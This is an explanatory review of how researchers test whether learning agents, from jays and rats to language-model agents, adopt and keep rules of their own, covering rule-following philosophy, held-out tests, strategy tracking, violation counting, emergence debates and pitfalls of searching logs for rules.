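# Measuring whether learning agents form and keep rules of their own over repeated tasks

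## What counts as following a rule, and what counts as reward

A learning agent is a system that observes its surroundings, acts on them and can change its later behaviour through experience. The term covers a jay in a laboratory, a person at a video game, a robot, and a program built on a language model. Agents that repeat a task often settle into patterns nobody asked for, such as a shortcut, a prohibition, or a handicap like a player's refusal to use healing items. Researchers in several fields study whether such a pattern is a rule that the agent has learned and keeps, or whether it comes from something else, such as the reward, the instructions, earlier training or the way the data was analysed.

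An invented example illustrates most of the distinctions. A simulated agent has to get from the entrance of a maze to the exit in each of 500 episodes, where an episode is one complete attempt. It earns one point for reaching the exit, whatever route it takes and however long it takes. Off the main path, a side corridor with a blue floor leads to an empty room. Entering the corridor carries no penalty. The agent goes in fairly often during the first hundred episodes, but by episode 300 it has stopped, and it never goes in again.

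An agent that avoids the corridor may have adopted a rule against it, but its behavior could also have many less interesting explanations. Much of the experimental work on this subject consists of ruling them out.

### Duller explanations

Lack of experience can keep an agent from learning an action. Reinforcement learning makes an action more likely when a good score follows it, so it can strengthen only the actions an agent tries, and every successful episode strengthens the main path. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) reports that when the right action is rare, each training run is all or nothing. From the agent's behaviour before training, the paper calculates how many groups of attempts would, on average, include one where the agent takes the action and succeeds. That number predicted which of 400 runs succeeded. An agent that takes an action once in a thousand attempts,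 and learns from attempts in groups of 16, will take it in about 1.6% of groups (1 − 0.999¹⁶). Over 50 groups, there is a 45% chance that it never takes the action. Two agents with identical training can therefore differ by luck in whether they learn to use a corridor.

Bad luck early on has a similar effect. Suppose the agent's first few visits to the blue corridor fell in episodes that went wrong for unrelated reasons. The agent then rates the corridor too low and stays away, so it never corrects the estimate. When it rates an option too high, it visits more often, and those visits correct the error. This asymmetry is called the hot stove effect. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proved that it persists even when the learner visits the poorly rated option less often rather than avoiding it entirely.

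Habit, which means repeating past choices more or less regardless of how they turned out, is easy to mistake for learning from reward. In *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, Collins (2025) reanalysed seven datasets with 594 participants. She found that people's choices were best explained by a fast working-memory process plus a slow habit-like one, neither of which works like a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

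There are other possible explanations. The agent may avoid the corridor only because it is blue. Its prompt may contain a hint, or its language model may have learned from stories about dungeons with dangerous side passages. Other agents in the maze may punish trespassers, which would make this a social norm. There may also be a hidden penalty, since many learning algorithms discount later reward, so any detour slightly reduces the discounted reward for reaching the exit, even if the recorded score is the same. And if the maze has forty corridors and the researcher picked this one after looking at the data, the pattern may be due to chance.

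### Reward, and the places where learning can sit

External reward is a score or feedback signal that comes from outside the agent and changes its behaviour. A remark typed into a chat window can be reward if the agent acts differently because of it, but a score that a researcher records and never feeds back to the agent is not.

Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, point out that resets between episodes let researchers sample attempts repeatedly from controlled starting conditions, which makes episode 40 comparable with episode 400. But a reset can also undo the consequences of earlier actions, so that a supply the agent used up reappears without warning. An agent that has eaten what it found at the end of the blue corridor may have good reason not to go back, even if a reset has replaced the food.

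An agent can store what it learns in its weights, in persistent memory, or in its current context. Weights are the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts. Persistent memory is text or code that the agent writes and can read in later episodes while its weights stay fixed. The current context is the instructions and recent events in the model's input during one session. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) adds the network's internal activations as a separate place, but here they can be grouped with the context. It classifies storage by where the information physically persists, so a note that the agent fetches from a file still counts as external memory while it is in the prompt.

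A researcher can use this bookkeeping to decide what to remove. Suppose the maze agent is a language model with a notes file. Starting a new session clears the context, and deleting the file clears the persistent memory. Loading an earlier checkpoint, a saved copy of the agent's weights or memory at one moment, undoes whatever the agent has learned since. If the agent enters the blue corridor once the file is deleted, the prohibition was stored in the file. *ENGRAM* (2026), a method for moving an agent's experience from stored records into its weights, includes a similar check. Before it removes a record, it compares the updated model without retrieval against the original model with retrieval.

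People disagree about whether a prohibition in a file is something the agent has learned. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) argues that it isn't, because the model reading the notes is the same frozen model every session, and a durable rule that doesn't depend on context needs weights, or some other part, that experience has changed. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* counters that memory can carry learning without any change to the weights, and that the test is whether later actions improve. Much of this disagreement is about whether the file counts as part of the agent. If the agent is the model plus its file, then experience has changed its behaviour, which is all the definition above requires. The critics are right that such a rule depends on the file, and anyone reporting one should say so. For robots, *Externalise the Memory* (2026) says that,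 to its authors' knowledge, nobody had run a controlled test of the question for embodied skill.

### Fitting a rule and following it

Behavior can fit a rule without being guided by it. A falling stone, for example, fits the law of falling bodies but is not guided by it. Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, illustrated the distinction with a story about Danish schoolboys. One school teaches English from an old Latin-style grammar and another from a modern one, but the two grammars allow exactly the same sentences, so all the boys end up sounding alike. Both grammars fit every boy's speech, but each guides only the half who were taught it, because a grammar guides speech only if it helps cause that speech.

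Quine reserved "guiding" for people who know the rule and can state it. Noam Chomsky's school of linguistics wanted a category between this and behavior that merely fits a rule, in which rules steer speakers who could never put them into words. Without calling this impossible, Quine asked what would count as evidence for it. His answer, which still holds up well, was that if two sets of rules allow the same sentences, some further observable disposition has to distinguish them.

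Most claims about rules in learning agents fall into this in-between category. In *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026), agents that learned to signal to each other under task reward behaved consistently with a rule for encoding their own state in a particular token. Nobody had stated that rule, and according to the paper, the agents never represented it as a rule. Barrett (2013), in *The Evolution of Simple Rule-Following*, would still count this behaviour as following the rule, not just fitting it, because he treats a rule as nothing more than a set of dispositions that turn a stimulus into an action. He says that rule-following in this sense is easy.

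A loose definition of rule-following is too easy to satisfy in the maze, so a stricter pair of definitions works better there. A regularity is a pattern in behaviour, whatever produces it. A rule is a general condition on action that the agent applies to cases it has not met before.

### Plus and quus

Unfortunately, new cases are where the philosophical trouble starts. In 1982 Saul Kripke, expounding Wittgenstein, imagined someone who has never added numbers as large as 57 and now works out 68 + 57. The person answers 125. A sceptic objects that by "plus" this person has always meant a different function, "quus":

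x quus y = x + y if x and y are both smaller than 57, and 5 otherwise.

Every sum the person has ever done fits quus as well as plus, so past usage supports the answer 5 as much as it supports the ordinary sum.

On the usual reading, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) follows, the sceptic grants perfect memory and access to every fact about the person's mind and behaviour, and asks which of those facts makes it true that the person meant plus. The problem is therefore not a lack of evidence. An instruction in the person's mind can't be the fact in question, because it is open to a deviant reading too. The person's dispositions are a more promising candidate but face two problems. They cover numbers only up to some size, and the sceptic can move the point of divergence beyond it. People also make mistakes, and a disposition to get certain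 sums wrong looks just like a disposition to compute some other function correctly. Philosophers have not settled the question. David Lewis replied that quus is a less natural thing to mean than plus, but Paul Boghossian objected that no obvious notion of naturalness covers both physical properties and arithmetical functions.

For the maze agent the difficulty is quite practical. At least three ordinary rules fit the record from episode 300 onwards, and it takes new situations to separate them:

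| Rule that fits the record | Repaint the corridor grey | New maze with a blue through-passage | Open the far end onto the exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep out of this corridor | stays out | goes in | stays out |
| Keep off blue floors | goes in | stays out | stays out |
| Keep out of dead ends | stays out | goes in | goes in |

An agent "goes in" if it enters the corridor about as often as in a control run, which is a matched run without the one ingredient being tested. The comparison is needed because an agent with no rule against a corridor may still not visit it.

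No set of tests can rule out every alternative rule. "Keep out through episode 500" also fits the record. A test in episode 501 can eliminate that rule, but "keep out through episode 501" would still fit. Experimenters can accept this because, unlike the sceptic, they only want to know which rules survive from a list of rivals that each have a plausible mechanism.

### What experimenters can do about it

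A held-out case is a test case that never appeared in the agent's practice or feedback. It helps only if the rival explanations predict different answers. *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (2021) shows how to arrange this, using objects that vary in colour and shape and carry labels such as "dax". If the test object has the same colour as the daxes and a shape the learner has never seen, a learner with a colour rule and a learner that relies on resemblance to stored examples will both say "dax", so the test cannot distinguish them. Other versions of the training set include direct evidence that shape does not predict the label. The colour rule still gives "dax", but resemblance now favours neither label.

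In an experiment Barrett discusses, experimenters put seven colours in an arbitrary order and rewarded jays for pecking the higher-ranked of two neighbouring colours. They then tested the birds on pairs they had never seen together. Pinyon jays chose the higher colour 86% of the time and scrub-jays 77%. Barrett takes this as evidence that the birds represented a linear order and applied it to the colours. That would make it a case of symbolic abstraction, which means representing a relation apart from the particular items that fill it. He also notes that the practice pairs did not determine the right answer for the new pairs. The experimenters could have rewarded colour 1 over colour 3 without contradicting anything the birds had learned, so the jays must already have had a bias towards linear orderings. Success on held-out cases therefore reflects both practice and prior bias, and a language-model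 agent's prior bias includes whatever it learned from its training text. A control run without the practice can separate the two.

The other method is intervention, which means changing one thing and checking whether the behaviour changes too. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) did this with language-model agents that had learned through reinforcement learning when to call on tools such as web search. A log of sensible-looking searches is consistent with both "search when the task needs it" and "search when the prompt contains certain words", so the researchers built prompts that contained those words but did not require the tool. Needless calls rose by up to 39%. The shortcut appeared only in agents that had already learned to use the tool reliably, so competence at the task does not prevent it.

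Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, think that even held-out tests are trusted too much, since a held-out set is also a finite record and is often close to the training data. They point to models that score almost perfectly on additions of the length they trained on but do far worse on longer ones, which resembles quus. They also gave models the rule. Qwen3-32B, an open model from 2025, received a digit-by-digit procedure for addition and had to write out every step. It got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right, but only 24 of those 90 came with a correct sequence of steps. A model could conceivably follow the procedure internally and write out the steps wrongly, so 24 is not an exact count of how often it followed the rule, but the result is still a good reason not to infer the rule from the answers alone.

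### Four claims

Talk of agents having their own rules runs together four claims, each stronger than the last and each in need of its own evidence.

1. There is a regularity. The maze agent enters the blue corridor less often than control runs do, by more than chance would produce. Logs and statistics can establish this.
2. The regularity extends to held-out cases, which is what makes it a rule. This takes tests like those in the table, on a frozen agent, one that cannot change its weights or memory during the test. Otherwise the test may teach the agent the very thing it is meant to detect.
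3. The rule survives the loss of reward. An agent has internalised a rule if the rule still guides its behaviour after the outside reward, instruction or enforcement that produced it has gone. The experimenter has to take those away and keep watching.
4. The rule restricts the agent although no task requires it. A self-imposed constraint rules out actions the agent could take, and neither the task nor an instruction calls for it. Here the researcher must show that the agent is able to enter the corridor (it does so on request, say) and must search the task, the prompt and the reward for anything that makes staying out worthwhile.

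The ordering is partly a convention. An agent can keep avoiding something after the reward for avoiding it stops, without extending the avoidance to new cases. That behaviour is a durable habit rather than an internalised rule.

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* proposes a measure that can be used to test whether a rule survives over time. Δ₀ is the initial gap in performance between the agent and a matched agent deprived of the experience, and Δ(d, m) is the gap after a delay d and an amount m of intervening experience. The ratio Δ(d, m)/Δ₀ is the share of the initial gap that the agent has kept. The measure was meant for gains in skill, but it also works for prohibitions. Suppose the maze agent enters the corridor 40 percentage points less often than its control just after training, and 30 points less often a thousand episodes later. It has then kept three-quarters of the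 avoidance. The paper computes the ratio only when Δ₀ is above zero, so that nobody mistakes a failure to learn for forgetting.

### Three meanings of "without reward"

Researchers who say a behaviour goes "beyond external reward" may mean any of three things, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

"Without reward" may mean that the agent receives no reward now. It received reward during training, the experimenter has since switched the reward off, and the behaviour continues. Reward could still have produced all of that behaviour.

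They may mean that the agent has never received any reward. One of the ten properties Meinert and colleagues would like continually learning agents to have is close to this. The agent should pick up reusable knowledge without relying on the task reward that later makes that knowledge useful. An agent that explores the maze before it receives any reward might qualify, but a language-model agent often won't. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* notes that reinforcement learning on outcomes shapes more and more of these agents, so an experiment that gives no reward may still start with an agent that earlier rewards have shaped.

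Or they may mean that this particular behaviour earns no reward, while other behaviour still does. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents earned 0.02 points for each message they sent during certain phases, and one of them began sending duplicates. It also began writing duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. The authors think the habit of duplicating messages spread to the diary because the two actions are similar. That is plausible, but their evidence is that both counts rose together late in a training run, and no experiment shows that one caused the other. The evidence also doesn't show whether the diary habit would outlast the reward for messages. Similarly, the maze agent earns a point for reaching the exit but is neither rewarded nor penalised for the corridor.

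The evidence on these questions comes from animal and human learning, reinforcement learning, tests of language-model agents and the philosophy of language. No single standard test covers all four claims. The neighbouring field of continual reinforcement learning, which studies agents that never stop learning, has the same gap. Meinert and colleagues compared a selection of its benchmarks with their list of ten properties and found that different benchmarks tested different parts of the list. They knew of no published evaluation that demonstrated all ten in one agent.

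## Measuring when a rule appears and whether it has exceptions

The maze agent stopped entering the blue corridor some time between episode 100 and episode 300. A researcher may want to know when it stopped and whether it now enters rarely or never. The researcher has to give less weight to old behaviour when dating the change, since an agent that has just changed still has a long record of doing the opposite. But the researcher has to keep every observation to show that the rule has no exceptions, because an entry two hundred episodes ago counts as much against the rule as a recent one.

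### Following a candidate rule choice by choice

*Tracking subjects' strategies in behavioural choice experiments at trial resolution* (Maggi, Hock and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method for dating changes in a subject's strategy. The researcher supplies a candidate rule and works through the log one choice at a time.

1. Score the choice. Set x = 1 if it is consistent with the rule and x = 0 if it isn't. If the rule had no bearing on that trial, skip it and leave the estimate where it was. In the maze, this happens whenever the agent never reaches the mouth of the corridor.
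2. Shrink the old evidence and add the new. With s as the running total of consistent choices and f as the total of inconsistent ones, s becomes γs + x and f becomes γf + (1 − x). The decay rate γ (gamma) is usually 0.9, so a choice loses a tenth of its weight with every later choice.
3. Update a Beta distribution, which is a curve over the numbers from 0 to 1. Its height at each number shows how plausible that number is as the agent's current probability of acting in line with the rule. Its two parameters are α = 1 + s and β = 1 + f if the researcher starts from a uniform prior, meaning a flat curve that favours no value.

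The peak of the curve is the most probable value, and with a uniform prior it equals s / (s + f). Here is the calculation for five choices, the third of which breaks the rule:

| Choice | x | s | f | Most probable value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.90 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.71 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 1 | 2.54 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 1 | 3.29 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

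The final value matches a plain count, four out of five or 0.80, because the violation came in the middle. It would have been 0.84 if the violation had come first and 0.76 if it had come last.

The 0.80 is an estimate of how often the agent's recent choices match the rule, whatever the reason for the match. It is not the probability that the agent has adopted the rule.

### Tests on simulated agents, rats and people

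Maggi's team first simulated an agent that chose between two options and switched strategy every 100 trials, using five strategies in all. They tracked eight candidate strategies and took the one with the highest value as their guess. With the decay parameter γ at about 0.9 or lower, the method detected each switch within 10 trials and identified the right strategy on more than 88% of trials. With γ = 1, which is ordinary Bayesian updating without decay, it detected none of the switches. Ordinary updating takes about as many trials to detect a switch as the agent spent on the old strategy, and by then this agent had switched again.

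The rats had to work out which of two levers gave a reward. Researchers usually date learning to the first of ten correct presses in a row, but Maggi and colleagues dated it to the first trial after which the most probable value stayed above chance until the end of the session. On the first rule the rats met, this put learning 30 trials earlier on average (trial 59 instead of trial 89). On the second rule, the two criteria gave similar dates. The difference on the first rule also mostly disappeared when the team required 95% confidence that a rat was above chance. So the date on which an agent "learned" something depends a good deal on the criterion used and the confidence required.

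One rat in a Y-shaped maze kept choosing the right-hand arm for over a hundred trials after the experimenters had moved the reward to whichever arm was lit. The lit arm varied at random, so the right-hand arm still held the reward about half the time, and the rat's persistence doesn't show that it would keep following a rule that was no longer rewarded.

In the human data, some people met the criterion for learning a rule when they were probably following a different one. Twenty people chose between pairs of symbols, and each pair came up 30 times. In one pair, one symbol usually won money, and in another, one symbol usually lost money. By the team's criterion, 13 people learned to pick the winning symbol and 5 learned to avoid the losing one, though those 5 managed it only towards the end. The team then tracked some other candidate rules for the same 5 people and concluded that probably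 none of them had learned to avoid the losing symbol. They seem to have been choosing by position on the screen, which happened to coincide with avoiding the losing symbol over the last few trials.

### When the true rule is not on the list

The position-choosers were found only because someone had added position to the list of candidate strategies. Maggi and colleagues worked out that when the true strategy is missing from the list, a wrong candidate's score settles at the share of trials on which the two strategies agree. For instance, when their simulated agent switched sides after every loss, the candidate "alternate sides" scored about 0.75, because the two strategies agree after every loss and on some of the other trials.

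The derived threshold for a task with n options is 1 − 1/n. If no candidate strategy scores above it, the true strategy is not among the candidates. A score above the threshold indicates at least a partial match, and a score close to 1 is strong evidence that the candidate is the true strategy or an equivalent one.

Prohibitions need particular care because an agent can easily obey them by accident. At a junction with four exits, an agent that picks at random avoids any given exit three-quarters of the time, so a score of 0.75 for "keep out of the blue corridor" would be no evidence of a rule.

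Rules can also count as "equivalent" when their content differs. The three rules that fit the maze agent's record (about this corridor, blue floors or dead ends) all score 1 on its later episodes, so the tracker can date the change they all describe but can't identify which rule the agent follows.

In *Infinite hidden Markov models can dissect the complexities of learning*, Bruijns, Lau and colleagues (2025) analysed 134 mice that turned a wheel to show which side of a screen held a pattern. Their model divides each mouse's record into states without needing a list of them in advance. A state is a way of responding to the pattern and to the mouse's own recent choices. The model adds a state when behaviour changes sharply and lets existing states drift from one session to the next. Most mice began by ignoring the pattern, then responded to it on one side only, then on both. New states mostly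 appeared at the very start of a session.

This is a good way to find regularities that nobody thought to list, but somebody still has to interpret a state before it can be called a rule. The authors also had to set in advance how far a state may drift between sessions, and they say this setting is critical to whether the model adds a new state or adapts an old one. A finding that behaviour changed "suddenly" therefore depends partly on the setting.

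### Why a good switch detector can't establish "never"

The decay that makes Maggi's method quick also limits what it can prove. The sum s + f can't exceed 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), however long the log is. At γ = 0.9, that is ten trials' worth of evidence. After a million choices without a violation, the curve is a Beta distribution with α = 11 and β = 1. It peaks at 1, but 5% of it lies below 0.76, so the method can't exclude an agent that breaks the rule nearly one time in four. Violations also fade, and after fifty more choices one carries only 0.9⁵⁰, or about half a percent, of its original weight. γ was chosen as a compromise between speed and stability, but these limits make the tracker the wrong tool for testing a prohibition.

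The right method is simpler and counts every opportunity to break the rule equally. If the agent has passed the corridor 300 times without entering, and had a 1% chance of entering each time, the probability of that record would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05. The record therefore rules out rates above about 1% at the usual 95% confidence level. In general, n opportunities without a violation put an upper limit of roughly 3/n on the violation rate, which statisticians call the rule of three. Thirty passes without an entry give a limit of about 10%, and a limit of 0.1% requires 3,000. A single entry in 300 passes raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

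No finite record can bring the limit to zero, so the researcher has to decide what rate of exceptions would matter. The calculation also assumes that the opportunities are independent and that the probability of an exception stays the same. If a frozen agent picks its actions deterministically and always starts from the same spot in the same maze, 300 episodes provide only one independent observation, so the starting positions and surroundings have to vary. Even then, the limit applies only to the kinds of situation in the sample. An agent that reliably keeps out of the corridor may still enter it when something blocks the main path.

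A researcher who starts counting just after the last known violation will always find no violations, because the starting point was chosen to exclude them. It is safer to use the tracker to date the switch, save a checkpoint some time after that date, and count violations in new episodes run from the checkpoint.

### Counting opportunities

The maze agent can break a rule against entering the corridor only when it reaches the entrance, so each arrival there counts as one opportunity to break it. Violations per step can be badly misleading when one group of agents has longer episodes than another.

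Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *MetaAct*. Their system turns a language-model agent's failures into rules written in code, which block the forbidden actions. They tested it on ScienceWorld, a text game of school science experiments. Some of its tasks require the agent to select the thermometer before the object it will measure, and getting the order wrong can end the episode immediately. Over 20 episodes, agents with the code rules took 625 actions. Agents without them took only 220, because a mistake often ended the episode within a step or two.

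Suppose each group broke the rule once in 14 of its 20 episodes. The rate of violations per action would be 6.4% for the first group (14/220) and 2.2% for the second (14/625). The first group would appear to break the rule almost three times as often, only because its episodes were shorter.

The paper therefore reports the share of episodes with at least one violation, which fell from 70% to 0% on ScienceWorld and from 40% to 1% on WebShop, a simulated online shop. This measure is also imperfect, because longer episodes offer more chances to break a rule. Here that bias raises the violation rate of the agents with the code rules, so it can't explain the drop. Measuring violations per opportunity would solve both problems, if the researcher can identify the opportunities in the log.

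The choice of which violations to count also matters. With all its rules switched on, the checker reported 78 violations by the ScienceWorld agents that had the code rules. All 78 were of a rule against pointless repetition, which the agents triggered by looking around more than once. That rule was the same in every condition and was irrelevant to the comparison. The checker reported no violations of the thermometer rule.

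The violation rate of zero is weak evidence of what the model learned, because code stopped the forbidden action from going through. When the same rules were written into the prompt as text, the violation rate stayed at 70% on ScienceWorld and was 39% on WebShop. In another test, the system blocked the action, showed the agent the rule it had just broken and gave it two more tries. The agents complied in 35% of these cases on ScienceWorld and 88% on WebShop. Measuring whether an agent has a rule of its own therefore requires counting the attempts that a guard blocked as well as the actions that got past it.

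### Averages that hide jumps

Suppose ten agents learn in separate copies of the maze. Each enters the corridor in every episode until it stops for good, the first after episode 30, the second after episode 60, and so on up to episode 300. The average entry rate falls from 100% to 0% in small, even steps, which looks like slow, steady learning on a graph. At episode 151 the average is 50%, although each agent's own rate is either 0% or 100%.

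*One Giant Leap for Categorizers* recounts William Estes's early warning that a mean curve could come from an infinite variety of individual curves. In 2004 Gallistel, Fairhurst and Balsam examined individual animals' learning curves from several standard experiments. They found that most animals changed abruptly, and argued that the familiar gradual curve came from averaging over the group. But learning is not always sudden. Justin Harris followed their suggestion and fitted a curve to each rat separately. His rats often started responding late, but their response rates then rose relatively gradually.

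In *Neurocomputational modeling of rule abstraction and memorization during probabilistic stimulus-reward learning*, Schlegelmilch, Dinu and colleagues (2025) had 44 people learn which of two creatures gave a reward. The creatures varied in three features. In one task, a rule combining two of the features gave the answer. In the other, there was no such rule and people had to memorise each creature. The average learning curves for the two tasks were nearly identical, and people solved both about equally fast. But individuals' accuracy rose from guessing to 80% correct over about 5 trials when there was a rule, and over about 28 when there wasn't.

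The study shows that a group average can hide a fivefold difference in how people learn. But because the experimenters told people which kind of strategy to use and trained them in it, we can't conclude from the study that a steep curve proves a rule in someone whose strategy is unknown.

Averages within a single agent can mislead too. A language model's overall error falls smoothly for most of training, but when Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) broke that error down in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, they found frequent sudden improvements, each on a particular group of examples. An agent's overall rate of rule-breaking might likewise decline gradually while the agent abruptly stops committing one kind of violation after another.

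Smoothing over time has the same effect, and Maggi's tracker is a form of smoothing. If an agent that has broken a rule for a long time switches to perfect compliance between one choice and the next, the tracker's value after k more choices is 1 − 0.9ᵏ. It passes 0.5 on the seventh choice and doesn't reach 0.9 until the twenty-second. The tracked curve therefore can't show whether the agent changed in a single step or over a dozen, and one has to check the raw choices to find out.

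### Scores that create jumps

All-or-nothing scoring can cause the opposite error by making steady improvement look like a sudden jump. Suppose an agent in a maze passes the blue corridor ten times in each episode, and the researcher counts an episode as a success only if the agent stays out all ten times. If it stays out with probability 0.80 at each pass, independently, it succeeds in 0.80¹⁰, or 11%, of episodes. Raising that probability to 0.85 adds 9 percentage points to the success rate, going from 0.85 to 0.90 adds 15, and going from 0.90 to 0.95 adds 25, bringing the success rate to 60%.

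A debate about language models made this point well known. In 2022 Wei and colleagues reported "emergent abilities", which small models lacked and which appeared rather suddenly in larger ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that the suddenness often came from the scoring. Many of the tests gave credit only for answers that were correct in every character. When the scoring gave partial credit, the same models' scores rose smoothly with size. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) argues more generally that if a test records only whether a hidden score has passed a threshold, the result can jump from 0 to 1 even when the hidden score rises gradually.

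That is mathematically correct and explains some of the reported jumps, but not all of them. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) disputes that the jumps disappear under better scores, citing tasks such as modular arithmetic where performance stays discontinuous.

The best evidence comes from training the same model many times. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on addition with numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits. They trained models of each size with hundreds of random seeds, which set the initial weights and the order of the training data. At many sizes the models fell into two clusters, one that could do the longer sums and one that couldn't. The clusters remained when the researchers replaced the all-or-nothing score with a continuous one, the model's error on its worst digit.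 As models got larger, average accuracy rose fairly smoothly because the share of successful models grew, but the most common result jumped. A researcher who trained one model per size could have reported either a sudden breakthrough or a steady trend, depending on the seeds.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found jumps within single training runs. They used five sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models, with ten seeds for each size. On tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence, they recorded the probability the model gave to the correct next token, a continuous score. This probability stayed close to zero for much of training, then rose sharply between one saved checkpoint and the next. The step at which it jumped varied from seed to seed, and in some of the smaller models it never jumped.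 Checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart for most of training, so a jump could have taken up to about that many steps.

Schaeffer's argument is best used as a first check. If a jump remains when an individual run is scored continuously, the scoring threshold didn't create it, but this doesn't show what the jump consists of. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on networks' internals, calls it an open question which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change in the mechanism.

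### Rules that come from searching

A long log contains many regularities, and some of them look like rules even if the agent has none. Suppose an agent with no rules is in a maze with 40 side corridors and enters each corridor in a random 10% of episodes. The chance that it has stayed out of any given corridor for the last 30 episodes is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. If a researcher had picked one corridor beforehand and found such a gap, the result would pass the usual 5% threshold. But the chance that at least one of the 40 corridors shows such a gap is 82%.

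Being free to choose the period makes it even easier to mistake a random gap for a rule. For one fixed corridor alone, the chance of a gap of at least 30 episodes somewhere in a log of 500 is about 90%. Someone who searches the log for a prohibition will almost certainly find an apparent one with a start date, and can easily explain its end as the agent "relaxing" its rule.

The simplest correction is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of candidates. With 40 corridors and a fixed end point, the agent would have to stay out of a corridor for 64 episodes instead of 29. This works only if the researcher knows the number of candidates, which is usually unknown. A person who notices that the agent avoids blue corridors would probably also have noticed if it had avoided narrow ones, left turns, or any corridor immediately after a failed episode.

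Agents that write their own rules can make the same mistake on their own. In one version of the system that Zhao, Wang and colleagues tested on WebShop, the agent wrote itself lessons in plain language. After three uses, it kept a lesson only if at least half of the episodes that used it had succeeded. The overall success rate was 22%, so a useless lesson would have a 12% chance of two or more successes in its first three uses. The system wrote about 76 new lessons over 100 episodes. If all of them had been useless and had faced that check, about nine would have passed. Zhao, Wang and colleagues point out that the surviving lessons' good records are partly a product of this selection. One surviving lesson had four successes in six uses, but this is weaker evidence that the lesson was useful because the system had discarded many others.

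### Setting up the runs

The obvious protection is to name the rule, the scoring, the period and the threshold before looking at the data that will test the rule. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) registered a prediction before scoring that restraint in giving advice would emerge at particular steps up in model size. It measured each step with Cliff's delta, which is the chance that a response from the larger model outscores one from the smaller model, minus the chance of the reverse. The four model families scored 0.05, 0.11, 0.21 and 0.40, so the prediction failed in all of them, even against the fallback threshold of 0.50. A later search found jumps of at least 0.5 in all four families on a different quality, emotional calibration, and the paper labelled that finding as exploratory. Without the registered prediction, this could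 easily have been presented as the main result.

Researchers can search the data for candidate rules as long as they test those rules on different data. For example, they can search half of the runs, write down the best few candidates, and then test only those on the other half. It's better to split by run than by time, because a quirk of one agent will usually show up in both halves of its own log.

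Independent runs also matter because a learning agent, like each animal in Bruijns and colleagues' observation, provides just one sample of a learning curve, however many trials it completes. We can learn a lot about one agent from five hundred episodes, but very little about whether others would adopt the same rule. Even if ten out of ten agents adopted it, that result would be compatible, at the 95% level, with a quarter of all such agents not doing so. Results can also vary so much between runs that any single one would be misleading. When Zhao, Wang and colleagues compared their automatically written code rules with hand-written ones on ScienceWorld, the differences in score for the three seeds were +6.8, −1.4 and −3.4.

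The researcher should plot each run separately, with the raw choices visible under any smoothed curve. If an average is needed, it helps to align the runs at the point where each agent changed instead of at episode 1. This alignment makes the change look sharper than it was, even in random data, so the control runs need to be aligned the same way.

Control runs are the most useful item on the list because they capture effects that the formulas leave out. The calculations for the 40 corridors assumed that an agent's choices in different episodes are independent. Real agents' habits drift, which produces longer gaps than independent choices would. A researcher can measure how much longer by running the entire search for rules, including the choice of corridor and period, on the logs of control runs in which the agent also learns. If the search finds three "prohibitions" per log in the control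 runs and four in the others, most of what it finds is unrelated to the ingredient under test. The same comparison works for suddenness, because the steepest change in a control group shows how steep a curve can get without the rule.

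## Experiments with a hidden shortcut in people and small networks

Someone who searches a log for rules can easily find one that isn't there. Psychologists avoid this by planting a regularity without telling the subjects. They know what it is and when it becomes available, so they can watch for the moment a subject starts to use it.

In the version of the Spontaneous Strategy Switch Task that Löwe, Touzo and colleagues (2024) used in *Abrupt and spontaneous strategy switches emerge in simple regularised neural networks*, people watched a cloud of moving dots and pressed one of two keys. The left key was correct for motion along one diagonal and the right key for motion along the other, which people had to learn from the happy or sad face shown after each answer. The dots were also either orange or purple. The colour was random for the first 400 trials. For the next 400, without any announcement,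 it predicted the correct key on every trial.

Accuracy on the hard trials shows who noticed the shortcut. On each trial, some of the dots moved together and the rest moved in random directions. When only 5% or 10% moved together, people got 60% and 63% right, respectively, and they had stopped improving by the time the colour became useful. The colour was always easy to see, so if someone's accuracy on these trials jumped after trial 400, that person had almost certainly begun to answer by colour.

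The researchers kept only the 99 people who had reached 85% on the easier trials by then and excluded the other 96, so the results describe people who had learned the original rule well. Earlier studies without this filter found similar switches.

### Measuring the switch

Instead of tracking each choice, Löwe and colleagues fitted a single S-shaped curve, a sigmoid, to each person's accuracy on the hardest trials:

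y = a + (b − a) / (1 + exp(−m(t − s)))

Here y is accuracy at time t, a is the person's accuracy before the colour became useful, and b is their final accuracy. The midpoint of the rise, s, serves as the moment of the switch. The parameter m controls how steep the rise is, and the slope at the midpoint is m(b − a)/4.

To find out how steep the curve could get by chance, the team had another 20 people do the task with random colours throughout. The steepest slope in this control group became the threshold, and 49 of the 99 people exceeded it. If the colour had made no difference, each person would have had about a 1 in 21 chance of having a steeper slope than all 20 controls. About 5 of the 99 would then have exceeded the threshold, so chance alone would not explain most of the 49.

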